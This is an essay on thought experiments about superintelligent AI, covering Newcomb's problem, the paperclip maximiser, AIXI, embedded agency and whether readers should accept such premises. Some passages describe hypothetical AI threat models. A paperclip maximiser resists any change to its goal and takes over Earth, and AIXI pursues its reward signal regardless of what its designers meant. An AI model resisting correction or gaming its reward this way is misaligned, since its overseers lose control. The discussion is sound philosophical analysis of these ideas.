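# Thought experiments about superintelligent AI, and whether to accept their premises

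## What these thought experiments are and what the superintelligent agent does in them

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Philosophers, decision theorists and writers on AI risk often ask readers to suppose that one exists, and then argue from this to conclusions about rational choice, morality or the future of humanity. Some of them expect that people will one day build such an agent. Others assume it only for the sake of argument, as a physics teacher assumes a frictionless plane. Readers disagree about whether to accept the supposition, and that disagreement is hard to judge without knowing what role the agent plays in the argument.

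The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a founder of the online forum LessWrong, described it this way in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). "A superintelligence from another galaxy" called Omega comes to Earth, sets down two boxes in front of you and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only box B. If you leave box A behind, it vanishes, so you can't come back for it later. Before leaving, Omega predicted your choice, and it put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that you would take box B alone. People have watched Omega play this game 100 times, and its prediction has been right every time.

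One player takes only box B, because he would rather have $1 million than $1,000. Another points out that box B is already either full or empty, and that taking the extra box leaves her $1,000 richer either way, so she takes both. The first player asks her why she isn't rich if she is so rational. She answers that Omega has chosen to reward people with irrational dispositions, and that it is too late for her to acquire one. According to Yudkowsky, most decision theorists agree with her. They hold that an agent should judge an act by what it causes, a view called causal decision theory, and that a choice made now can't affect whether the box was filled. Yudkowsky sides with the one-boxer. He thinks something has gone wrong when a person calls a choice irrational but envies the people who made it.

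The players argue from Omega's record and the order of events, not from its superintelligence or the galaxy it came from.

Omega was a late addition to the puzzle. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick, who heard it in 1963, published it in 1969. Nozick asked the reader to suppose a being whose predictions you trust enormously, one that has often predicted your choices and those of people like you and has never, so far as you know, been wrong. This being need not be superintelligent, and Nozick mentioned a visitor from another planet with an advanced science only in a parenthesis, as a story one might tell. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), published in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, Nozick made the being a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to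 check a theory of terrestrial psychology, and added that we may instead imagine it is God. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) lets readers choose between a genie, a superior intelligence from another planet, a supercomputer that can scan your mind, and God. The problem works with any of these beings because it depends on the reader's confidence in the prediction, and the being's nature only supplies a reason for that confidence.

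The detailed rules have also changed. In Nozick's version, the being leaves the second box empty if it foresees that the player will choose at random, such as by flipping a coin. In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on a site that explains mathematics and AI alignment, Omega predicts the coin flip as well, and box A burns up if the player leaves it. Each of these rules removes a way for readers to avoid the dilemma. The rules also become easier to accept as the agent becomes more powerful. Few people would believe that a psychologist could predict a coin flip, but a reader who has already accepted Omega can accept this with little further difficulty.

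### Where the agent came from

Writers used an imagined intellect to make points about human reasoning long before there were computers. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, described an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that can analyse all this data. Nothing would be uncertain to such an intelligence, and it would know the whole past and future. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. Laplace did not suggest that it exists, and he thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it, despite its success in astronomy. He argued that the path of a single molecule of air is as fixed as the orbit of a planet, and differs only in that we can calculate the orbit. In his view, people need a theory of probability because they are partly ignorant, and he used the imagined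 intelligence to show what complete knowledge would be like.

Laplace's intelligence knows everything but doesn't act on what it knows. Nozick's being, introduced a century and a half later, predicts only your choice, with near certainty. It acts on that prediction by filling a box or leaving it empty, so it can create a problem for a theory of how to choose. LessWrong's wiki page on Omega likens Omega to Laplace's demon, or to the closest thing to the demon that could exist in our universe. The page also notes that writers have used the name loosely. Omega is a perfect predictor in some puzzles and an almost perfect one in others, and in some it also has enormous power.

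The other ancestor is the ultraintelligent machine, which the statistician I. J. Good defined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good was writing about a machine he thought engineers would soon build, rather than offering a device for sharpening intuitions.

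In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, took up Good's subject and gave the machine a goal. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest people at almost everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify, because it was clever only in one narrow domain. Corporations and the scientific community don't qualify either, because they aren't integrated enough to count as one intellect. You cannot, for example, have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The paper also introduced the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

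By 2008, writers could draw on two traditions of imagining a superior mind. In one, nobody expected to encounter such a mind, while in the other, its inventor expected it to exist within decades. Yudkowsky used both, as have most people who have since written about Omega and paperclips. Much of the disagreement over these thought experiments comes from readers who assume a story belongs to one tradition when its author was working in the other.

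### What the agent does

In Newcomb's problem the agent is a predictor. Its strength matters because a reader who thinks the predictor might be wrong will try to outwit it. Some of the readers who wrote to Gardner did this. If the being made its prediction only after they had begun to think about the problem, they planned to settle firmly on taking only the second box, let the being read that intention, and then, they hoped, change their minds at the last moment and take both. Nozick remarked that they gave the predictor too little credit. They were asking whether they could bluff, when the problem asks which choice is rational. A stronger predictor makes the bluff pointless, so readers have to answer the original question.

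Omega also serves as a truthful informant. Suppose a philosopher asks whether you should keep a promise to someone who has since died, when breaking it would harm nobody. Most readers will look for a harm. The family might find out, or you might get into the habit of breaking promises. Now suppose Omega, which never lies or errs, tells you that nobody will find out and that your habits won't change. You then know these things, and you have to say what you think about the promise. A human witness couldn't serve this purpose, because it is always reasonable to ask how he knows, and a reader who would rather not answer can use that doubt to avoid the question.

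The role requires more than intelligence, though, because a very intelligent being could still lie. The author has to stipulate separately that Omega is honest, and usually that it is indifferent too, or readers will start to question its motives.

A superintelligence can also be an opponent without human sympathies, as in Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008). In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two criminals in separate cells, and each must choose whether to stay silent (cooperate with the other) or testify (defect). If both stay silent, each serves a year in prison. Testifying takes a year off your own sentence and adds two to your confederate's. Each therefore does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but if both testify, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Yudkowsky called this standard version fake because it works only if you care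 nothing for your confederate, and people can't stop caring just because they are told to. The thought of the other prisoner serving three years bothers them a little, so their own sentence is no longer all that matters to them.

In his replacement, four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. Humanity can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which wants S to make paperclips. Each side has one chance to seize an extra share, but doing so destroys some of the substance. The two sides have never dealt with each other before and never will again.

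| | Humanity cooperates | Humanity defects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser cooperates | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips |
| Maximiser defects | no lives saved, 3 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Humanity saves a billion more people, and the maximiser gains a paperclip. But if both defect, a billion people die whom mutual cooperation would have saved. Yudkowsky also stipulated that the maximiser feels neither pleasure nor pain, so readers have no reason to sympathise with it. A decent person would therefore prefer that humanity defect while the maximiser cooperates, unlike in the textbook version, where readers are simply told to have this preference. Yudkowsky did not say what he would do, and when commenters took him to be recommending defection, he replied that he had not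 said that.

A commenter who teaches game theory objected that nothing was wrong with the standard version, because the entries in a payoff table are supposed to sum up everything a player cares about, including sympathy, as every decent textbook explains. Yudkowsky answered that however often you tell beginners this, it works about as well as telling a jury to ignore what it knows about how things turned out. I think both are right, the commenter about the theory and Yudkowsky about the students.

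The alien affects whether a reader believes the entries in the table, but it doesn't change the entries themselves. The maximiser doesn't have to be very bright, since the case only requires that it can follow the game and doesn't care about us.

In the fourth role, the agent pursues an alien goal, as the paperclip maximiser does. This example appears twice in Bostrom's 2003 paper. The first is in a list of ways in which artificial minds may differ from ours. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, with no urge to rebel, or it might want only to manufacture paperclips and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. The second is in a discussion of what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.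 Neither the programmers nor the machine is malicious. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) later named the underlying idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

This role depends on the agent's power. People could switch off a weak paperclip maximiser, so Bostrom's story requires an agent that can thwart any attempt to stop it. He thought it plausible that the first superintelligence would have that power.

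Writers use a superintelligent agent for such different purposes because it removes several distractions at once. Ordinary agents are ignorant, make mistakes and feel for each other, and other people can usually overpower them. Any of these facts can draw a reader away from the question. A writer can often manage without a superintelligence. The philosopher James Joyce, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, uses a psychologist as the predictor in a version of Newcomb's problem. But then the writer has to assure readers that the psychologist's predictions are reliable. "Suppose a superintelligence" is shorter, and it covers objections that the writer hasn't thought of yet.

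### Three ways of accepting a premise

To accept that there is a superintelligence can mean several things. Take three sentences about the paperclip maximiser:

- Suppose that a superintelligence wants nothing except paperclips.
- If someone builds a superintelligence that wants nothing except paperclips, it will turn the Earth into paperclip factories.
- Someone will build a superintelligence that wants nothing except paperclips before the year 2100.

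The sentence that begins with "suppose" is a stipulation, which the reader accepts as true within the thought experiment without committing to it elsewhere. Evidence about computers is irrelevant to it, though a reader can still object that the description contradicts itself or that the case is a poor way to approach the question. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) use this feature to distinguish thought experiments from the speculative methods that designers use to picture possible futures. Those designers sort futures into the probable, the plausible and the merely possible, whereas someone constructing a thought experiment picks any scenario that captures the relevant features, however unlikely, and deduces what follows from it.

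The "if" sentence is a conditional claim about the world, and a very improbable condition doesn't weaken it. To challenge the claim, you have to describe how someone could build such a machine and the Earth could still survive, perhaps because the machine can't get control of the factories. Saying that nobody would build one doesn't challenge it. The encyclopedia entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips make a good illustration partly because people are so unlikely to give a machine that goal. They also carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

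The last sentence is a forecast. It needs evidence about what people will build and when, and neither of the other sentences provides any. Someone can be confident in the conditional and still think the outcome is very unlikely. For example, someone who is 90% sure that a paperclip superintelligence would destroy the Earth, but puts the chance that anyone builds one at 1 in 1,000, should put the chance of the Earth ending this way at 0.9 × 0.001, or about 1 in 1,100.

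Authors often make more than one kind of claim in the same work, which is legitimate, but readers can easily lose track of which is which. In his 1965 article, Good asks the reader to adopt a definition of the ultraintelligent machine, argues that such a machine, if built, would set off an intelligence explosion, and forecasts that people would probably build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this doesn't affect his conditional argument, which never relied on the date. Bostrom was more careful, saying only that he saw no good ground for giving a negligible probability to superintelligence within the lifetime of some people then alive, and that the prospect would deserve serious thought even at a small probability. He was writing about superintelligence in general and made no forecast about paperclips.

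Readers already disagreed about the premise in the 1970s. Nozick reported in Gardner's *Scientific American* column that, of the first 148 people who wrote in with an answer to Newcomb's problem, 89 would take only the second box and 37 would take both. Another 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four argued that the predictor cannot exist, and five proposed some way to cheat. Many who would take only the second box added that they would do so even if the predictor were barely better than a coin toss. Nozick's better-known remark, quoted in Slate, is that people split almost evenly and each half thinks the other silly, but these letters clearly favored taking only the second box.

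People take three main positions on whether to accept the premise of a superintelligent agent. Some think a reader should accept it for the sake of argument and answer the question. Others think a reader may reject a set-up that is impossible, incoherent or too remote from life to teach anything. A third group would replace the premise with a weaker one, such as a predictor who is usually right or an AI only somewhat more capable than people, and see how much of the argument still holds.

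## The case for accepting the premise

Defenders of far-fetched premises think that people often avoid hard questions by disputing the details of a scenario, and that a good thought experiment prevents this. In one example, a doctor could save ten dying patients by killing a healthy traveller, who has no family and has told nobody where he is, and using his organs. Someone might say the doctor shouldn't, because people often reject organs from random donors and the patients would soon die anyway. That is right about transplants, but the person hasn't said whether the killing would be wrong if the organs matched perfectly, and may not know.

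People who argue for accepting the premise ask about the least convenient possible world, a version of the case with no facts that would let you avoid the hard question. If the case is whether a doctor should kill a healthy traveller to save ten patients who need organs, then in that world the traveller's organs suit all ten. One reader suggested a cleverer way out, in which the patients draw lots and the loser's organs save the other nine. Another replied that in the least convenient world, only the traveller has the right blood type. The lottery showed that its inventor would rather sacrifice a patient who had agreed to the risk than a stranger who hadn't, but it didn't settle whether to kill the traveller.

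### Pascal's wager with Omega in it

Omega is useful here because it can rule out an excuse in one sentence. The standard example is an argument by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. He reasoned that if there is any chance that God exists and rewards believers with infinite happiness, believing is the better bet, because you stake only something finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* cites Ian Hacking's description of the argument as "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory".

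Many atheists reply to Pascal's wager that God might value intellectual honesty, and so might reward sincere doubters and punish anyone who believed for the sake of a prize. Either belief or doubt could then earn the infinite reward, so the wager gives no reason to convert. In the least convenient possible world, Omega, a hypothetical superintelligence, tells you that God doesn't care about honesty that much and that only two possibilities remain: there is no God, or Catholic teaching is true in every detail. The question is then whether you would convert.

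If you would still refuse Pascal's wager after accepting its premise, then the possibility of a God who rewards honest doubters was not your reason for rejecting it. Perhaps you think it wrong to give up your own judgement for a reward, however large. If you would convert, then your rejection depended on a claim about what God rewards, and you have reason to find out how likely that claim is.

The answer affects what you should do next. Suppose someone accepts that he ought to give most of his money to the poor, but says he won't because corrupt rulers would steal it. If he means it, he will look for a country without such rulers, or for a charity that can bypass them. If he buys a television instead, the rulers weren't what was stopping him. Defenders of the method therefore allow you either to reject the argument outright or to accept it and name the fact that keeps it from applying to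 the real world. They object if you name that fact and then don't consider what to do about it.

Some readers objected that the example changes the question, because Omega's word is evidence. Pascal was addressing people who had no evidence either way. Here, a being that never errs has singled out one religion from all those people have ever believed in, and that should make you take it much more seriously.

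If Omega says that either there is no God or Catholicism is true, how much more seriously you should take Catholicism depends on why Omega said it. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 2 chance that no God exists, and you spread the other half evenly over 1,000 religions, so Catholicism gets 1 in 2,000. Omega might have decided in advance to tell you whether the truth is one of these two. Its answer then rules out the other 999 religions but doesn't change the relative odds of the remaining two, so Catholicism rises only to 1 in 1,001. But perhaps Omega always names atheism and one religion, choosing the true religion if there is one and a random religion otherwise. The chance that Catholicism is true and Omega names it is then 1 in 2,000. The chance that there is no God and Omega names Catholicism is half of 1 in 1,000, which is also 1 in 2,000. The two are equally likely, so your confidence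 in Catholicism should rise to 1 in 2.

A reader who converts on hearing this may simply be following the evidence, so we learn little about Pascal's argument from his answer. A refusal is more informative, because he is turning down a better bet than Pascal offered. The problem arises because a character states the stipulation, which makes it look like testimony. The author can fix this by also stipulating that Catholicism still has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being true. One participant in these discussions does this for himself, by assuming that Omega adjusts his beliefs directly.

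### Changing the subject

A LessWrong user called TimS made a different case for accepting the premise in *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* (2012), using an example from criminal law. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, a person knowingly causes a result only if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. In the example, Bob sets fire to a house with Charlie inside, and Charlie dies. Bob threw salt over his shoulder, which he sincerely believes protects everyone in a burning building. TimS asks whether Bob knowingly killed Charlie.

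Bob did not have the state of mind the Code defines, since he thought Charlie was safe. TimS conceded that a court would convict him anyway, because no jury would believe his story about the salt, and that the jury would probably be right. But proving a state of mind is a separate topic from defining it, and someone who keeps returning to the trial will never learn the definition. In the trolley problem, you can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. TimS thought that people who answer by saying they would call the police make the same mistake.

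The title suggests that readers should never do this, but TimS later added a note saying that his thesis was "Notice and Justify changing the subject", which is easier to defend. Someone might hear that a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous, and reply that no company would choose such a goal. He has then switched from a conditional claim to a forecast. The forecast may well be the more important topic, but he hasn't yet addressed the conditional.

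Discussing a situation that can't occur can still be useful. Some rationalist writers call the opposite assumption the direct application fallacy, because it treats knowing what to do in a situation as the only reason to discuss it. Physics teachers set problems about falling objects without air resistance because students who can't solve those won't solve the harder ones. Programmers judge an algorithm by how it would behave on ever larger sets of data, though every real set is finite.

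An impossible case can also expose a fault that appears in possible ones. Suppose a model predicts an outcome with the formula 10 / (*x*(*x* − 5)), where *x* is the number of people in some situation. With no people, the formula divides by zero. A defender of the model might dismiss this failure because there is always at least one person, but looking into why it happens would show that the formula also fails with five people.

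Critics of this argument say that some imaginary cases teach nothing, and that whoever proposes one should explain how it connects to real life. This request is reasonable, and a reader can ask "how will you tie this back to reality?" without refusing the premise or accepting that the answer will be useful.

### How an unreal case can refute a real principle

Many people feel that no conclusion about the actual world can follow from premises about an imaginary one. The philosopher Michael Huemer called this a logical error in an essay on Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, which holds that people ought to pursue their own interests. The economics blog EconLog quoted his discussion at length in 2014. He gave the form of the argument as follows:

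1. If A, then (if B, then C).
2. If B, then not C.
3. Therefore, not A.

A is the principle under test and B is the hypothetical case. Both premises are conditional, so neither asserts that B is true or even likely. The conclusion, that A is false, is unconditional.

Huemer used the argument against egoism, the view that the right act is whatever best serves your own interests. Suppose a homeless man is blocking your way to work and you are carrying a disintegration ray. Nobody will ever find out what you do, you will feel no guilt, and the man will never be of any use to you. Walking round him would take you a few seconds. If egoism is true, it would be right to vaporise him. But it would surely be wrong, so egoism is false. Nobody owns a disintegration ray, but that doesn't affect either premise.

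Huemer added that "if A, then B" here has its everyday meaning, that B would be true if A were. Logic textbooks also use the material conditional, which counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. The argument would fail on that reading. Nobody has a disintegration ray, so "if you had one, vaporising him would be right" and "if you had one, vaporising him would be wrong" would both be true, and both would be consistent with egoism. With the everyday "if", only one of them can be true, provided that the situation is possible. A critic can therefore answer the argument by showing that its premise contradicts itself.

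Daniel Kendrick, a reader of the blog, made a similar argument. He said that the facts would have to be very different for the man to be worthless to you in every way. The man might be a corpse or an attacker, or the world might be so short of resources that everyone must kill to live, and in these cases it is less clear that killing him is wrong. Kendrick was right that a stipulation can bring other changes with it, and that readers should check for them. But an innocent person can be useless to you without being a corpse or an attacker. You would lose nothing if some strangers died, and the egoist needs a reason not to kill them that doesn't depend on what they can do for him.

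Another reader, Hansjörg Walther, suggested that the egoist could restrict his principle to situations people can expect to encounter. Cases involving disintegration rays would then not refute egoism. A rule of thumb can be limited in this way, but the egoist meant to explain what makes acts right. If killing the man would be wrong even when it served your interests, then something besides your interests matters. It probably matters in ordinary life too, where it is harder to see because the prudent act is usually also the decent one.

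A third objection was that this form of argument proves too much, since an author could stipulate that any theory approves of any atrocity. But the author can't simply stipulate the first premise, which has to follow from the theory. A theory that forbids killing the innocent will not recommend killing this man, whatever details the author adds about rays and witnesses.

Huemer defended unrealistic cases by arguing that real ones change too many things at once. He borrowed an example from David Hume, who imagined that everyone's money doubled overnight and nothing else changed. The country would have the same goods and workers, so nobody would be richer, and everyone could double their prices. History contains no such case, because no government has ever doubled the money supply without also moving wealth from some people to others. Huemer called imagining one change in isolation a conceptual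 control, by analogy with laboratory controls.

Lawyers do something similar when they take a case they know well and change one fact to see whether the result should change. *In Defense of Weird Hypotheticals* (2021), by the law professor and psychologist Barbara Spellman, defends much sketchier cases too, but for a narrower purpose. She mainly wants to know why people answer as they do, rather than what they answer, and she thinks finding out requires comparing several versions of a case.

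One series of experiments she describes bears on whether people can reason about strange situations at all. Participants saw four cards showing A, B, 4 and 7, and had to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Most turned over the A, but few turned over the 4, which would break the rule if it had a vowel on its back. They did far better when the rule was that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 21. Familiarity alone didn't explain this, since people did badly with a rule that anyone eating haddock must drink gin. Another version described an isolated tribe whose members must tie a piece of volcanic rock round one ankle before going out at night. Only 28% of participants knew whom to check, but 86% did when the experimenters explained that the tribe believed the rock kept away vicious spirits.

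Experiments on deduction have found that people can reason well about a world unlike their own if they understand the point of its rules. Because deductive problems have right answers, these results offer less support for relying on moral intuitions about far-fetched cases, which many philosophers distrust. They do suggest that an author should explain what a stipulation is for.

### Supposing unlimited computing power

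Researchers who want to know how a superintelligent machine would think have their own reason for accepting an impossible premise, which Yudkowsky explained in an entry on *unbounded analysis*. This is his name for studying programs that would need more computing power than the physical universe allows.

His main example is chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine then on tour. Poe correctly argued that a person must be hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He thought gears could do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that chess required a mind because no move follows necessarily from the position and the opponent may do anything.

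In 1950, Claude Shannon described a machine that would play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end, then working backwards to find the best first move. The search is finite because the rules end a game in a draw after long enough without a capture or a pawn move. But no computer could finish it, and Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 47 years later, after programmers had found several new ideas, including ways of skipping moves that can't matter.

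Shannon had resolved a confusion that Poe still had. More gears wouldn't have helped Poe, because he didn't know what the gears should do. Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* draws the general lesson that if you can't solve a problem with infinite computing power, you certainly can't solve it with less. Anyone who can't describe a solution that uses infinite computing power is missing an idea that faster computers won't supply. Stipulating infinite computing power, like stipulating matching organs in the traveller's case, removes an excuse for avoiding the hard part of the problem.

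A solution that assumes unlimited computing power may teach very little about the practical one. You could sort a list of 20 names by trying every possible order until you found the alphabetical one, but there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A good sorting method works very differently and needs fewer than 100 comparisons. In chess, though, the practical programs happened to keep Shannon's idea of searching through moves.

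The best-known unbounded agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It receives observations and rewards from an environment it knows nothing about at first, and it chooses its actions by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

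The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be running the world, and *U* is the universal computer that runs these programs. AIXI keeps the programs that would have produced everything it has observed so far, and weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length ℓ(*q*), so that simpler worlds count for more. A program 10 bits long gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one 20 bits long gets about a millionth. The sums then average the total reward over what these programs predict, and each "max" picks the best action at its step, from the present step *k* to the final step *m*.

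Yudkowsky called AIXI a watershed because it was the first complete description of a superintelligent agent, so people could say exactly what was wrong with it. For instance, the term in square brackets in AIXI's equation specifies its goal. That goal is to maximize the reward signal, regardless of what its designers meant the signal to represent.

### What AIXI leaves out

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, raised the most serious objection to this ideal. They compared AIXI, which is outside the world it acts on, to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, since he isn't in it. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model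 of it. The world may contain copies of her, and what happens in it can alter or destroy her. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody has a solution for an agent that might drop an anvil on its own head, to use Yudkowsky's example.

It is even unclear what choosing means for Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and knows its own program. The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it richer than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. An agent that searches long enough always finds a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect the search to fail.

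To see why, consider the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". Suppose this statement had a proof. The agent would find it and take the $5. It would get $5, so the first half would be true. It would not take the $10, so the second half would also be true, because a material conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that the statement is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, whenever you can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, you can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. The material conditional is the thin "if" that Huemer warned against, and an agent that reasons about its own choices needs a better one.

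A world with two such agents causes a different problem. AIXI considers only environments that a computer program can compute, or at least approximate from below, and no program can do either for AIXI itself. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, the first AIXI therefore doesn't consider any environment that contains a second one, and the proofs that AIXI does well no longer apply. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything it sees. People had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail, and the paper's results were mixed.

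Despite their objection, Demski and Garrabrant did not give up on ideal agents. They said that AIXI made them feel they understood Alexei, and that they wanted the same kind of understanding of Emmy. But their objection does show that an idealisation may remove the difficulty someone wanted to study, making the solution come too easily.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an agent trying to safely build a successor that keeps its goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and see what it does. But this only works if the successor is smaller than the agent, and the interesting case is a successor at least as capable. Yudkowsky advised saying exactly what the easy solution left out and requiring the next attempt to include it. He added that a paper being very easy to write is a warning sign.

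### The premise in recent use

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer for a 2026 collection, requires readers to suspend disbelief on nearly every point. Conitzer wanted to know what it would mean to align a superintelligence, that is, to get it to do what people want. He suspected that such a machine would have options that people can't imagine, but no human author could give examples of them. So he put people in the machine's place and wrote the imaginary memoirs of humans whom ants have somehow aligned with the ants' wishes.

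In the first memoir, the humans do just what ants would ask of them, building bridges for the colony and spearing anteaters. When a disease kills the ants, the humans have no idea what to do, because no ant ever wanted them to study medicine. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms to have more to kill. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. In another, the humans understand the fungus that is killing the ants but are only allowed to give information, and they have no way to explain infectious disease to an ant. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that ants would want to travel at close to the speed of light.

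Conitzer admitted that the story makes no sense in many ways. Ants could never have brought this about, and it is unclear why such humans would write memoirs. He said he would love to hear about any mistake that changes what a scenario implies, but that other mistakes don't matter for his purpose. This is a useful way to sort objections to any thought experiment. For example, the memoir about giving information would lose its point if humans could in fact explain disease to ants, but not if humans couldn't make spears.

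He also asked whether researchers who talk about superintelligence have such a being in mind. Some may be thinking of a machine only a little more capable than the best human experts, or of one that is better than us at a few dangerous skills. He thought those cases deserve study, and asked only that people say which one they mean.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) complained that when he discusses superintelligence, people "change the premise" by telling him what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can't do. He compared this to refuting a claim about rockets by describing bicycles. He took no position on how close language models are to superintelligence.

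Nielsen took another objection much more seriously. Perhaps a superintelligence wouldn't speed up science very much, because science depends on observations, and some of them take years. He thought such a machine would remove many of these bottlenecks, though new ones would appear. Someone who raises this objection grants that the machine exists and disputes what would follow, so they are answering his argument.

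The complaint has limits, because Nielsen also guessed that superintelligence is probably one to three decades away, and what language models can and can't do is relevant to that guess. He acknowledged that many of his concerns would be less pressing for a reader who expects even human-level AI to take many decades.

### Loaded and insincere hypotheticals

The argument so far assumes that the questioner is honest, but several people in the discussion under *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* pointed out that this is often untrue. One wrote that in real debates, people build their own position into the hypothetical, so anyone who accepts it has already lost. Another gave the example of asking an opponent of guns what he would do if a gun were the only way to kill Hitler. The questioner only wants a concession that he can use in an argument about gun laws.

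TimS thought that refusing a loaded question changes the subject, which is sometimes a good idea, but that it is better to point out that the question is loaded. Another participant suggested answering the question and then challenging its use. For example, you can say that you would of course choose the option that doesn't involve torturing puppies, then ask what that has to do with the original point. This works when the questioner is relying on the answer to imply more than it does, but less well if other people will repeat the answer without its context. A reader of EconLog observed that anyone who says in public that torture might be right to stop a nuclear bomb may soon be called pro-torture, and that it is unfair to call people anti-intellectual for declining such a question.

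Another contributor objected that nothing limits how inconvenient the least convenient possible world can be. For any theory of rational choice, you can imagine an Omega that checks whether you follow that theory and punishes you if you do. Every theory fails in some such world, so a failure there is no reason to prefer one theory to another. Newcomb's problem comes close to this, which is why the woman who took both boxes could complain that Omega was rewarding irrational people. Yudkowsky answered, in the essay that described her, that Omega cares only about which boxes you take, not how you decided.

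People often resist a hypothetical because they don't trust the person asking. One participant has a polite response when someone disputes his hypothetical. He says he infers that they don't trust his motives, that this is fair, and that perhaps they can return to the subject once he has earned their trust. When asked, he said this works poorly in practice, but better than anything else he has tried.

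## The case for refusing the premise

Some readers trust the person asking but still won't suppose that a superintelligence exists. They may think that the story leaves out facts the answer depends on, or that people can't judge anything so strange. They may suspect the author of assuming the conclusion. Some think that nobody can say anything about what such a mind would do. None of these objections depends on how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence.

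### What else is true in that world

In *Real People* (1988), Kathleen Wilkes argued that philosophers should stop using imaginary cases to study personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person over time. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017) explains her reasoning. Like Huemer, Wilkes compared thought experiments to laboratory experiments, in which only one thing should change at a time. Someone who invents a case should therefore keep the rest of the imaginary world the same as ours.

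One of the stories Wilkes had in mind involves people who split in two, like amoebas. Readers have to say whether either half is the original person. In a world where people did this, a university might double in size every few days. The story doesn't specify which half would own the house or serve the prison sentence, so readers make up their own answers, often without noticing. Wilkes thought this was why readers of the same case so often disagree.

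A thought experiment with an impossible premise can still be useful, depending on what we want to learn from it. Imagining a person travelling at the speed of light can teach us something about particle physics, but not about what a human being can survive. Wilkes thought that imagining people who split in two was like the second case. Biology rules such people out in the world we know, and a world where they could exist would differ from ours in ways nobody has described, so we have no idea what we would say about anything there.

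The same worry applies to Omega. Suppose it tells you that nobody will ever find out if you break your promise to a dead friend. If Omega visits once and speaks only to you, the world is otherwise like ours, and your ordinary ideas about promises still apply. But if Omega answers anyone who asks, lenders could find out in advance who will repay them, and would have little need for a borrower's promise. It is hard to say how much promises would matter in that world, and a reader who pictures it may judge the case differently from one who pictures ours.

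The paperclip maximiser leaves even more unsaid. Bostrom's story has one machine that can turn the Earth into factories, and nothing that can stop it. Engineers who could build this machine would probably have built others nearly as capable, and people might have learned to use those for defence. Whether the maximiser wins depends on such facts. Newcomb's problem, by contrast, needs little background beyond the boxes and Omega's record. If Omega had been visiting for centuries, parents might bring up their children to take one box, but this wouldn't settle which choice is rational.

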